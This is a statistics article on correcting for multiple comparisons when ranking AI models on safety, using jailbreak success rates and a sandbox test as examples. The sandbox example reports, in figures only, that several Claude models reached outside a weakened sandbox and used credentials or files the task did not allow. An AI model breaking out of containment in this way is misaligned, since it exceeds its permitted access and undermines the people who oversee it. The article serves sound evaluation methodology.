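# Multiple comparisons in AI safety rankings: when "model A is safer" is statistically justified

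## What a safety ranking claims and how its errors add up

The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that at least one of them shows a difference that is only chance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. It arises constantly in safety testing of AI language models, because developers, government institutes and public leaderboards put many models through many tests, score each test in more than one way, and then publish claims such as "model A is safer than model B". The standard remedies, called corrections for multiple testing, require stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. Researchers disagree about whether these corrections can support a safety ranking, and about which of them fits.

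For example, Anthropic recently tested several of its Claude models on tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39% for the older Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of scenarios at more than 1,800 and adds a fourth model, Sonnet 5.5, at 5.1%. Calculations that use the scenario count are approximate because it comes from a news report.

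Mythos 5.2 has the lowest score of the four. That justifies calling it safer than Mythos 5, which scored 36 percentage points higher, but not safer than Opus 5.5, which scored only 0.2 points higher. Most readers would judge both cases correctly, but the reasons need explaining because many gaps in safety reports fall between these two sizes.

### Observed scores and true rates

Each scenario, a single prompt or task, is called an *item*. A *suite* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. A *metric* is a number that the evaluator computes from a model's responses to a suite, and the *judge* is the person, rule or model that classifies each response as harmful or not. Many safety suites consist of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Their usual metric is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which the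 judge ruled that the model complied.

One suite can yield several metrics that leave very different impressions. Faisal describes a related Anthropic test, Siren, with more than 1,700 fixed scenarios in 26 weakened sandboxes. The newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios from the same runs, they used what they found there in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

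"Mythos 5.2 used outside material less often than Opus 5.5 in this test" describes observed scores, so it is true if the counts are right and needs no statistical test. "Mythos 5.2 is less prone to use outside material than Opus 5.5" is an inference about true rates. A model's true rate is the *estimand*, the quantity that its score is meant to estimate. Here it is roughly the share of scenarios in which the model would use outside material, given an endless supply of scenarios of the same kind. Observed scores can differ from true rates by chance, because a model can behave differently when the same scenario runs again and because the 1,800 scenarios are only some of those the designers could have written. Someone choosing between models wants the inference, since their own tasks are not in the suite.

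Researchers use p-values and confidence intervals to draw conclusions about true rates from scores. A *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. By convention, researchers call a gap significant when p is below 0.05, so a comparison between two models with equal true rates has a 5% chance of a false positive. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

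If each model faced 1,800 independent scenarios, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 has a p-value of about 0.73. The confidence interval runs from a true rate 1.3 points lower for Mythos 5.2 to one 0.9 points higher, so the data are consistent with either order. For the advantage of Mythos 5.2 over Mythos 5, the interval is 33.5 to 38.3 points. The scenarios are probably not fully independent (Siren's 1,700 came from just 26 environments), and such dependence usually widens both intervals. But even if the 1,800 scenarios held no more information than 100 independent ones, the interval for the advantage over Mythos 5 would still be 26 to 46 points.

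A p-value of 0.73 also doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are equally safe, because the interval leaves room for a true difference of about a point in either direction. Developers often claim parity in release announcements. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2 but has stricter safeguards, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, while Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. Supporting such a claim would take a narrow interval around zero, since a test may fail to find a difference only because it had too few items.

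These calculations treat the models as though each had met its own separate set of scenarios. When two models face the same items, a *paired comparison* usually does better. The evaluator takes the difference between the two models' results on each item and averages those differences. With n items, the variance of that average is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two models' item scores and ρ is the correlation between them. If the items that trip up one model tend to trip up the other, ρ is positive and the uncertainty shrinks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, prefers paired comparisons for this reason, and builds them into evalstats, a software package for analyzing AI evaluations. They need the results for every item, though, and a developer that publishes only percentages leaves outsiders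 unable to run them.

### From one comparison to 450

Safety reports usually make more than one comparison. A single summary paragraph in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 5, many times. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. It scored about the same on child safety and mental health, slightly lower on election integrity, and was slightly more even-handed on political prompts. The election result is described as "within the margin of error", but the results around it are not. The next paragraph reports that Opus 5.5, working as an agent, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models in that evaluation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the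 "best scores of any model to date" on an automated audit of its behavior across thousands of simulated scenarios.

These results are compatible, since they come from different suites. But with enough results, a writer can find some that favor either model, and a few of those will do so only by chance.

Suppose an evaluator tests 10 models on 5 suites and reports 2 metrics for each suite, such as ASR and the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. Ten models form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair allows 5 × 2 = 10 comparisons, for a total of 450. If the models are truly equal on every metric, each comparison still has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, so the evaluator should expect 450 × 0.05 = 22.5 significant differences, all of them false.

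The expected number of false positives is the same whether or not the comparisons are independent, but false positives cluster when comparisons share a model's score. A model that gets lucky on one suite will beat several rivals there at once, which can look like a particular strength against, say, role-play attacks. A reader may take five significant results for five pieces of evidence when they all come from one lucky score.

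The *family* is the set of comparisons whose overall chance of error the evaluator wants to control. The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. For m independent comparisons between equal models, each tested at the 5% level, the FWER is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 40% for 10 comparisons and 90% for 45. The 45 pairs among ten models are not independent, because each model appears in nine of them, and for a single metric the FWER is a little over 60%. With five separate suites, it exceeds 99%.

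The best-known remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which tests each of m comparisons at level α/m, where α is the error rate the evaluator will accept for the whole set of comparisons. For 450 comparisons and α = 0.05, a gap needs a p-value below about 0.00011, which means it has to be nearly twice as large as one that just passes the ordinary 5% test. The Holm procedure, a stepwise form of Bonferroni, keeps the same limit on the overall error rate and rejects at least as many null hypotheses.

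In the sandbox test, whether one difference is significant depends on how many comparisons are in the family. Sonnet 5.5 used outside material in 5.1% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Under the same assumptions as before, that gap of 2 percentage points has a p-value of about 0.0025.

| Comparisons in the family | How they might arise | False positives expected if all models are equal | Bonferroni threshold | Does p ≈ 0.0025 pass? |
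|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one pair, one metric | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 4 models, one metric | 0.3 | 0.0083 | yes |
| 45 | 10 models, one metric | 2.25 | 0.0011 | no |
| 450 | 10 models, 5 suites, 2 metrics | 22.5 | 0.00011 | no |

The evidence about Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is the same in every row. Only the number of other comparisons changes, and much of the disagreement over corrections is about whether that number should matter.

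Small teams can also face a family of comparisons this large. Arawjo gives the example of a developer choosing the best combination of 8 models and 5 prompts on a test of 30 items. Comparing each of the 40 combinations with every other means judging 780 pairs on those 30 items.

### Why the guarantee must hold whichever differences are real

The count of 22 false positives is based on the assumption that all ten models are equally safe. Nobody believes that about a real leaderboard, so a method that controls errors only when all the models are equal would be of little use for ranking.

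One such method starts with a single test, at the 5% level, of whether all ten models are equal on everything. The evaluator goes on to the 450 separate comparisons, each at the 5% level with no correction, only if that test rejects equality. When the models really are equal on everything, the evaluator reaches the second step only 5% of the time, so the FWER is at most 5%.

If one model is far worse than the others, as Mythos 5 was in the sandbox test, and the other nine are equal, the overall test correctly rejects equality almost every time. The evaluator then goes on to the separate comparisons, and because of that one bad model, the overall test no longer protects against false positives among the other nine. These nine account for 36 pairs × 10 = 360 comparisons, in which the evaluator should expect 18 false positives. It is easy to make the same mistake informally. The 39% for Mythos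 5 proves that the four Claude models are not all alike, but it has no bearing on whether Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5.

*Weak control* of the FWER is a guarantee that holds only when there are no real differences at all. *Strong control* holds for every possible mixture of real and absent differences. A ranking needs strong control because the evaluator does not know in advance which differences are real. Bonferroni provides it. If m₀ of the m comparisons are between truly equal models, each of these has at most an α/m chance of a false positive. The probability of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities, which is at most m₀ × α/m and therefore never more than α. With one bad model and nine equal ones, this bound is 360 × 0.05/450, or 4%. The proof does not depend on which comparisons are between equal models or on whether the comparisons are independent,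 but it does assume that each p-value is valid.

### How seldom benchmark papers test their results

Most published benchmark comparisons include no uncertainty estimate or statistical test, so they have nothing to correct for multiple comparisons. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviewed 445 benchmarks from research on machine learning and language processing. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, the review screened 46,114 articles that six major venues published between 2018 and 2024, and only 16% of the 445 benchmarks it kept used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that corrected for multiple comparisons cannot be higher, since a correction requires a test or an interval, and it is probably a good deal lower.

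The figure is at best a rough guide to what developers do in their own safety reports, because the review drew on leading conferences and could miss benchmarks that industry laboratories release without peer review. *EvalSafetyGap* also cautions that missing statistics do not turn every reported difference into noise. A gap of 36 points on 1,800 scenarios is real even if no one reports a p-value. But readers cannot tell whether a gap of two or three points is real or accidental without more information. Even an interval may not settle it, because 27% of the benchmarks in the review relied at least partly on convenience sampling, that is, on items that were easy to obtain. For those benchmarks, it is hard to say what larger supply of items the true rate refers to.

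Arawjo partly blames software, since almost none of the tools for small-scale AI evaluations quantify uncertainty. In proposed guidelines, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, have begun asking evaluators for confidence intervals. But Arawjo observes that such calls often don't recommend particular methods.

There are four main views on how to handle the 450 comparisons. The strictest is that anyone who publishes a table of comparisons must correct for all of them. Others would let the wording of the claim decide, so that "A is safer than B", about a pair named before the test, is treated differently from "A is the safest of ten". Advocates of joint estimation would replace the separate correction with one statistical model fitted to all the scores, which pulls extreme results toward the average. Some researchers would establish valid measurement first, because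 they think no threshold can make a comparison valid if its suites or judges do not measure the same thing for both models.

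## The view that every comparison must be corrected, with Bonferroni and Holm

A list of four models in order of safety, A, B, C, D, implies six claims: A is safer than B, C and D; B is safer than C and D; and C is safer than D. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) defines a model's true rank as one plus the number of models that are truly better, so one pair in the wrong order makes the ranking false. On the strictest view, anyone who publishes such a list must therefore include every pair in the family of comparisons, even pairs the text never mentions.

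The best argument for correcting every comparison is that the publisher of a leaderboard cannot know which pair a reader will look up. One reader wants to compare the top two models, while another can only afford the fifth and the eighth. If the publisher corrected only for the pairs that somebody found interesting, the choice of pairs would depend on which gaps looked large, and picking out large gaps is how chance differences get published. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gives a more general reason. Separate questions can be answered separately as long as nobody combines the answers, but in most applications people use all the answers together to form a general picture, and a safety ranking is such a picture.

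Shaffer's *Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (1995) describes a precedent from American education, a national report that compared school achievement in 40 states and other jurisdictions. The report tested each of the 780 pairs at 0.05/780, or about 0.00006. Shaffer points out that a state interested only in its own standing could reasonably test its 39 comparisons at 0.05/39, or about 0.0013, and would then find differences that the national report did not count as significant. A defender of the strict view can accept this and still argue that a published table has to serve all 40 jurisdictions at once.

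### Bonferroni from the union bound

For each pair of models, the *null hypothesis* is that their true rates are equal. To reject it is to declare a difference. Let E₁, …, E_k be the events in which a test rejects a null hypothesis that is true. The *union bound*, or Boole's inequality, is

P(E₁ or E₂ or … or E_k) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(E_k).

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts twice any outcome in which two of the events happen. Bonferroni tests each of m hypotheses at level α/m, so the sum of the probabilities of false rejections has at most m terms, each at most α/m, and cannot exceed α.

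The double counting also makes Bonferroni conservative. When comparisons share a model, their false positives tend to occur together, so summing the error rates of the individual comparisons overstates the chance of at least one false positive. Max-t thresholds remove some of this conservatism by using the correlations in the data.

The m shares of α can be unequal, as long as they add up to α. A developer who cares most about whether a new model is safer than its predecessor could test that pair at 0.025 and the other five pairs among four models at 0.005 each. The developer has to fix the shares before seeing any results, since otherwise they would give the largest share to whichever gap looked most promising.

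Shaffer warns that a family-wise error rate of 5% is commonly misread to mean that 5% of the declared differences are false. If all the models are equal, every declared difference is false, and the correction only ensures that the chance of a table containing any is at most 5%.

### Holm's procedure

Holm's improvement starts from the observation that Bonferroni always guards against all m null hypotheses being true, even after the data have shown that some are false. The steps are:

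1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger than that, stop and reject nothing.
3. Otherwise reject that hypothesis and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after with α/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and leave that hypothesis and all the remaining ones unrejected.

To prove this, suppose that m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. By the union bound, the probability that any of their p-values is α/m₀ or less is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. So with probability at least 1 − α, all their p-values are above α/m₀. In that case, when the procedure first reaches a true null hypothesis, it has rejected only false ones. There are m − m₀ false ones, so at least m₀ hypotheses remain and the threshold is at most α/m₀. This hypothesis's p-value is above that, so the procedure stops without having rejected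 any true null hypothesis.

The argument uses only one fact about probability, the union bound, which holds however the tests depend on one another. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) extends the result to a wide class of stepwise procedures, provided that each single step has a limited guarantee of its own and that rejecting more hypotheses never makes the remaining ones harder to reject.

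The proof assumes that every p-value is valid, and repeated checking breaks that assumption. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and applied Holm's correction to all pairwise comparisons. When they analyzed the data once, at a planned point, 3.3% to 3.6% of runs produced at least one false statement, depending on the test. When they checked at 200 points as the results came in, 30% to 51% of runs did. Holm's guarantee therefore doesn't hold for an evaluator who watches the standings and stops once the order looks clear.

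Suppose that paired comparisons of models A to D give the six p-values below, that the observed order is A, B, C, D, and that α = 0.05. The last column shows the *adjusted p-value* for each hypothesis, which is the lowest overall error rate at which Holm's procedure would still reject it.

| Pair | p-value | Uncorrected (0.05) | Bonferroni (0.0083) | Holm threshold | Holm | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
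| A–D | 0.001 | reject | reject | 0.0083 | reject | 0.006 |
| A–C | 0.004 | reject | reject | 0.0100 | reject | 0.020 |
| B–D | 0.012 | reject | no | 0.0125 | reject | 0.048 |
| A–B | 0.020 | reject | no | 0.0167 | no, stop here | 0.060 |
| C–D | 0.030 | reject | no | not reached | no | 0.060 |
| B–C | 0.300 | no | no | not reached | no | 0.300 |

Uncorrected testing finds five significant differences, Bonferroni finds two, and Holm finds three. Both corrections find that A differs from C and D. Holm also finds a difference between B and D because, once A–D and A–C are found significant, it corrects only for the remaining comparisons. An uncorrected report could present the whole order with a single tie between B and C, but neither correction separates any two neighbors in the ranking.

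Holm's procedure gains most over Bonferroni when some differences are so large that rejection is nearly certain. Holm compared the two procedures on ten independent tests. The null hypothesis is true in four of them, the true effect is six standard errors in another four, and it is three standard errors in the remaining two. Bonferroni rejects both of the last two null hypotheses with probability 0.44, and Holm's procedure does so with probability 0.57. Leaderboards often resemble this example, with a few very unsafe models among many similar ones.

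In the sandbox test from the previous section, three of the six pairs involve Mythos 5, whose 39% is far from every other score. After rejecting the null hypothesis for those three pairs, Holm compares the next p-value with a threshold of 0.0167, while Bonferroni still uses 0.0083. If the 1,800 scenarios are independent, Sonnet 5.5 differs significantly from Mythos 5.2 (p ≈ 0.0025) and Opus 5.5 (p ≈ 0.007) under both methods, but Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 don't differ significantly from each other under either.

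### Closed testing and the gain from logic

Holm's procedure is a special case of *closed testing*, which *Closed testing using surrogate hypotheses with restricted alternatives* credits to Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel. The paper names pairwise comparison of several groups as the method's most common use. "A equals B" is part of several larger statements, such as "A, B and C are all equal". To reject "A equals B", the evaluator must test and reject both it and every larger statement that includes it, each at the full level α. For four groups, Shaffer lists five statements to test: all four are equal; A, B and C are equal; A, B and D are equal; A equals B and C equals D; and "A equals B" alone.

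This controls the family-wise error rate because one of the combined statements contains exactly the equalities that are true. Evaluators can wrongly reject one of those equalities only if they also reject that combined statement. Because the combined statement is true and they test it at level α, the probability of any false rejection is at most α.

Any valid test works for the combined statements. Hommel (1988), in *A Stagewise Rejective Multiple Test Procedure Based on a Modified Bonferroni Test*, notes that using Bonferroni for each of them gives Holm's procedure. Six hypotheses have 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, and Bonferroni rejects a combination of k hypotheses if its smallest p-value is at most α/k. Rejecting the hypothesis with the smallest p-value overall requires rejecting every combination that contains it. The strictest threshold among these is α/6, for the full set of six. Once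 that hypothesis is rejected, the remaining combinations have at most five members, so the next threshold is α/5. Continuing this way takes at most six comparisons instead of 63 tests.

In a ranking, most of those 63 combinations cannot occur, because if A and B differ, C cannot equal both of them. In 1986 Shaffer used this to make Holm's procedure more powerful. Among four models, once one equality is false, at most three of the six can be true, which happens when three models are equal and the fourth differs. After the first rejection, the threshold can therefore rise from α/6 to α/3, where Holm allows only α/5. The divisors are 6, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 instead of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. For five groups and ten pairs, Hommel gives 10, 6, 6, 6, 6, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1.

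In the worked example, Shaffer's version still rejects only three hypotheses, because 0.020 is above 0.0167. If the p-value for B–D had been 0.015, Shaffer's version would have rejected that hypothesis and Holm's would not. With more models, the divisor falls proportionally less after the first rejection. With ten models, it falls from 45 to 36. The threshold for the first rejection never changes, so the refinement adds no rejections when nothing passes Bonferroni.

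### Nine language models on one benchmark

Full correction looks less severe on a large benchmark. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for comparing language models and tries it on nine models from a table that Meta's Llama team published in 2024. The scores are accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions that measures capability rather than safety. Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs of models, although the analysis highlights only the eight pairs of neighbors in the ranking.

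Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after Holm correction: GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o (0.8). All three have an adjusted p-value of 0.065, because Holm's method never gives a comparison a lower adjusted p-value than one with a smaller raw p-value. Correcting for every comparison removed these three claims from the ranking and left the other 33 pairs significant.

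Even those three failures are doubtful, and Chandrahas calls the count an upper bound. Only each model's average accuracy was public, so Chandrahas rebuilt a set of right and wrong answers with the same average for each model and compared the models as though they had answered different questions. Pairing the models' real answers by question would have reduced the uncertainty.

This bound may be very loose. A normal approximation from the published accuracies gives uncorrected p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029. The smallest narrowly misses its threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.0167. The library instead estimates p-values by random shuffling, and its adjusted value implies about 0.022. With a paired test, a correlation of only about 0.1 between two models' results on the same question would bring the p-values for all three gaps below their thresholds, so the true number of failures could well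 be zero. The re-analysis shows how to apply the strict view to a leaderboard, but it is weak evidence about how many published ranks are noise. It is weaker still for safety suites, most of which have far fewer than 14,000 items.

### From "different" to "safer"

A rejected null hypothesis means that two true rates are not equal. A ranking also requires knowing which model is safer. In practice, people reject equality and then read the direction from the scores. Reporting that A is safer when B is safer is a *directional error*, or Type III error. Shaffer calls it probably more severe than a false positive between equal models, and it clearly is for someone choosing a model on safety grounds.

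The family-wise error rate for tests of equality does not include directional errors, in which the less safe model is declared safer. If every pair of models differs by a hundredth of a point, no null hypothesis is true, so no rejection can be a false positive. The error rate is then zero by definition, even if half of the declared directions are wrong.

Bonferroni limits both false rejections and conclusions in the wrong direction without further assumptions. With m comparisons, the chance of a false rejection for two equal models is at most α/m. For two unequal models, the usual two-sided test identifies the wrong model as safer with probability at most α/(2m), because only one tail of the distribution produces that error. By the union bound, the probability of at least one error of either kind across all m comparisons is at most α. In the worked example, "A is safer than D" and "A is safer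 than C" are therefore justified as stated.

The proof for Holm's procedure does not carry over to directional errors in the same way. The procedure relaxes its thresholds according to how many null hypotheses can still be true. If two models have a tiny real difference, their null hypothesis is false and isn't counted, but the test can still get the direction of the difference wrong. According to *Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller and Solari, 2023), Shaffer proved in 1980 that Holm's procedure on two-sided p-values controls directional errors if the test statistics are independent and meet a further condition, which normal distributions satisfy. Shaffer's 1980 work also gave a counterexample with independent statistics that follow the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does.

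Pairwise comparisons are not independent, since A–C and A–D both use A's score. Guo and Romano (2016), in *On Stepwise Control of Directional Errors under Independence and Some Dependence*, state that to their knowledge all earlier proofs for stepwise procedures with directional decisions assume independence. They prove results for some kinds of dependence, but for new procedures that they introduce. In the example, Holm adds the claim that B is safer than D to Bonferroni's two claims, so there is no general proof that supports the direction of this added claim. The practical risk is probably small, because average scores over hundreds of items are much closer to a normal distribution than to a Cauchy distribution.

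There is more reason to worry about Shaffer's refinement. *Partitioning for Confidence Sets, Confident Directions, and Decision Paths* (Finner, Tang and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2013 finding by Westfall and others that using logical relations among equalities can fail to control directional errors. It gives the example of a drug trial that tests for a benefit in one subgroup of patients, in the other, and in all patients together. If any two of these three effects are exactly zero, so is the third, so a test that uses this logic goes from correcting for three hypotheses to correcting for only one after rejecting one hypothesis. But if the drug helps one subgroup and harms the other by more, two of the three claims of benefit are false, and the test corrects for only one. In a calculation the paper cites, a procedure of this kind had a directional error rate of at least 6.4%, where its users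 would expect 5%.

The remedy is to make direction part of the hypotheses. For each pair, the evaluator tests both "A is no safer than B" and "B is no safer than A", and rejecting the first means concluding that A is safer. With M models there are M(M − 1) such hypotheses. Declaring the wrong model safer is now an ordinary false positive, so Holm's proof applies unchanged. Heller and Solari confirm that this version is valid under any dependence among the tests, and Khosravi and Huo describe it as the standard way to build rank intervals.

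This version of Holm loses some power. The example now has 12 hypotheses. The one-sided p-values in the observed directions are half the two-sided ones, so the three smallest are 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.006. Holm's thresholds for them are 0.05/12 = 0.0042, 0.05/11 = 0.0045 and 0.05/10 = 0.005. The claim about B and D fails because 0.006 is above 0.005, which leaves the evaluator with the two claims that Bonferroni supported. Guo and Romano cite a 1986 proof by Bauer and others that this version of Holm can be improved only slightly without further assumptions.

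The claim would be justified if we also assumed that no two models are exactly equal. The statistician John Tukey, quoted by both Guo and Romano and by Heller and Solari, thought it foolish to ask whether two effects differ, because they are "always different" in some decimal place. Under this assumption, exactly one of the two one-sided hypotheses in each pair is true, so only 6 of the 12 can be true together, and the union bound allows a threshold of 0.05/6 = 0.0083 for each. B–D passes at 0.006, so we can also claim the direction of the difference. Shaffer rejects Tukey's premise, arguing that some changes may have no effect and others have one too small to matter, so equality can be a reasonable way to frame the question. If exact ties do exist, the higher threshold limits the error rate only to 10%.

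### What the corrections leave out: size and equality

A buyer who knows that B is safer than D still needs to know by how much. Bonferroni's tests have simple matching confidence intervals for the size of each gap. With six pairs, the evaluator calculates a 99.17% confidence interval for each gap instead of a 95% one, and at least 95% of the time all six intervals contain their true gaps. Holm noted that his stepwise procedure cannot produce smaller confidence sets than Bonferroni's.

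To put a lower bound on a gap, an evaluator has to test and reject each smaller value in turn, such as 0, then 0.5 points, then 1 point. Finner and colleagues explain that stepwise procedures gain power because they don't test the positive values for pairs they have already settled, and so need less correction. As a result, these procedures can establish that a gap is above zero but usually not that it is above anything larger. Finner and colleagues give the example of an Alzheimer's trial that compared several doses with a placebo. A single-step method and its stepwise version found the same two doses effective. The single-step method also gave lower bounds of 1.806 and 0.006 for the two benefits, which shows that one was substantial and the other barely established. The stepwise version gave lower bounds of zero for both. More complicated intervals for stepwise procedures exist, but Shaffer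 notes that they are sometimes less informative than the single-step ones.

In the worked example, a report that combined Holm's tests with Bonferroni's intervals would show a significant difference between B and D, but the interval for that difference would include zero. Both results are valid under their own guarantees, but few readers would know how to interpret them together.

Failing to reject equality did not prove that Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were equally safe, and it does not prove equal safety after a correction either. In the worked example, Holm did not reject equality for A–B, B–C or C–D. If that meant the models in each pair were equally safe, all four would be equally safe, but A and D differ.

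Correcting across a large family of comparisons guards against false claims of improvement, but it also makes a test more likely to miss a real difference, including a decline in safety. This is awkward for the strict view when the claim is that two models are equally safe. A developer whose new model complied with more harmful requests than the old one (p = 0.001) could include that result in a family of 450 comparisons and truthfully report no significant difference after correction.

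## Simultaneous intervals, sets of possible best models and rank ranges

Requiring a report to give intervals makes it harder to hide a decline in safety among 450 comparisons. If the new model in the last example had an ASR 4 percentage points higher than the old one's, the Bonferroni interval for the difference would run from 0.7 points lower to 8.7 points higher. A reader could see that the data are consistent with a large decline in safety but almost no improvement.

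*Simultaneous intervals* apply the strict view to the size of every gap. With 95% probability, all of them contain their true gaps, so the guarantee covers even a gap that a reader picks out afterwards because it looks striking. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, make the same point about intervals for ranks. If these hold jointly, they stay valid for any subset of models that someone chooses after seeing the results. Simultaneous intervals are wider than *marginal intervals*, each of which holds with 95% probability on its own.

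### The max-t interval for paired differences

The *max-t method* avoids the double counting in Bonferroni's union bound by estimating how large the biggest error in the table tends to be.

In a paired comparison of models A and B on n items, the difference on an item is 1 if only A complied, −1 if only B complied and 0 if both did the same. Let D be the average difference and SE its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. If δ is the true gap, the error in standard units is

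t = (D − δ) / SE.

The interval from D − c × SE to D + c × SE contains δ exactly when |t| is at most c. With many pairs, all the intervals contain their true gaps exactly when the largest |t| is at most c. So c should be the value that the largest |t| exceeds in 5% of repeated studies.

The distribution of the largest |t| depends on how the models' results are correlated, which nobody knows in advance. The evaluator can estimate it with a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeated studies by drawing new samples from the data:

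1. Compute D and SE for every pair of models from the real results.
2. Draw n items at random with replacement. For each item drawn, keep the results of all the models together.
3. Recompute every gap and its standard error from the drawn items, giving D* and SE*, and calculate |D* − D| / SE* for each pair.
4. Record the largest of these values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as c.
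6. Report D ± c × SE for every pair.

Keeping each item's results together preserves the correlations between models. Step 3 subtracts D because the real data serve as the population from which the samples are drawn. If the suite contains several rewordings of one harmful request, the evaluator should draw whole clusters of rewordings instead of single items.

The bootstrap approximation can fail badly on small suites. If two models refuse all 50 items, every difference is zero, so the SE is zero and the interval is a single point. Yet 50 refusals out of 50 are compatible with a true ASR of up to about 6%.

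### Tukey's and Dunnett's methods

Tukey's method (1953) gives the max-t threshold for all pairs without resampling. It assumes that the scores have independent, normally distributed errors. If the errors also have equal variance, the largest |t| depends only on the difference between the highest and lowest error, and statisticians have long had tables for that difference. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, note that in this case Tukey's method gives the shortest intervals of any method that makes all intervals equally wide.

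Dunnett's method, from 1955, covers a smaller family, in which every model is compared with a single reference, such as the model a company currently uses. The thresholds for ten models and large suites are:

| Comparisons | Number | Max-t threshold, in standard errors | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair named in advance | 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Nine models against a reference (Dunnett) | 9 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
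| All pairs (Tukey) | 45 | 3.16 | 3.26 |

The choice of family matters far more here than the choice between max-t and Bonferroni, which changes interval widths by only about 3%.

Tukey's threshold also suits paired data if every two models' results are equally correlated, for instance because some items are hard for all of them. The shared part cancels out of each difference, so ten models still need a threshold of 3.16. Pairing helps by making the standard errors smaller. A bootstrap threshold falls well below Tukey's only when some comparisons nearly duplicate others. For example, if the ten models are really five models in two almost identical versions each, 40 of the 45 pairs compare different models, but the chance of an error among those 40 is little higher than it would be among ten pairs.

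For the sandbox test, Tukey's threshold for four models is 2.57. The next table again treats the 1,800 scenarios as independent and the models as unpaired.

| Gap in use of outside material | Observed (points) | Marginal 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 minus Mythos 5.2 | 0.2 | −0.9 to 1.3 | −1.3 to 1.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 minus Opus 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 to 3.1 | 0.1 to 3.5 |
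| Sonnet 5.5 minus Mythos 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 to 3.3 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| Mythos 5 minus Sonnet 5.5 | 33.9 | 31.4 to 36.4 | 30.7 to 37.1 |
| Mythos 5 minus Opus 5.5 | 35.7 | 33.3 to 38.1 | 32.6 to 38.8 |
| Mythos 5 minus Mythos 5.2 | 35.9 | 33.5 to 38.3 | 32.8 to 39.0 |

The simultaneous intervals support the same five differences as Holm's procedure, and they also show the direction and size of each. Mythos 5 is at least 30 points worse than each of the others. Sonnet 5.5 may be only a tenth of a point worse than Opus 5.5, and if the standard error were 5% larger, the interval would include zero.

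### The set of models that could be safest

Dunnett's method requires the evaluator to choose the reference model before seeing the scores. Many readers would like to use the safest model, but nobody knows which one that is. The model with the lowest ASR is a poor substitute, because its score is probably low partly by luck.

*Multiple comparisons with the best* solves this by testing, for each model, the hypothesis that it is the safest. Finner and colleagues explain that this needs little correction because only one model can be the safest, so only one of the hypotheses is true. An evaluator who tests each at the 5% level therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting the true one. Correction is needed only within each test, because each test compares one model with all the others. These comparisons are one-sided, since the only evidence against a model being the safest is that another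 model did better. With ten models, each test involves nine such comparisons, whereas a full ranking involves 90. The threshold is Dunnett's one-sided value, 2.42, compared with 3.16 for all pairs.

If all gaps have the same standard error, the set of possible safest models contains every model whose ASR is less than 2.42 standard errors above the lowest ASR.

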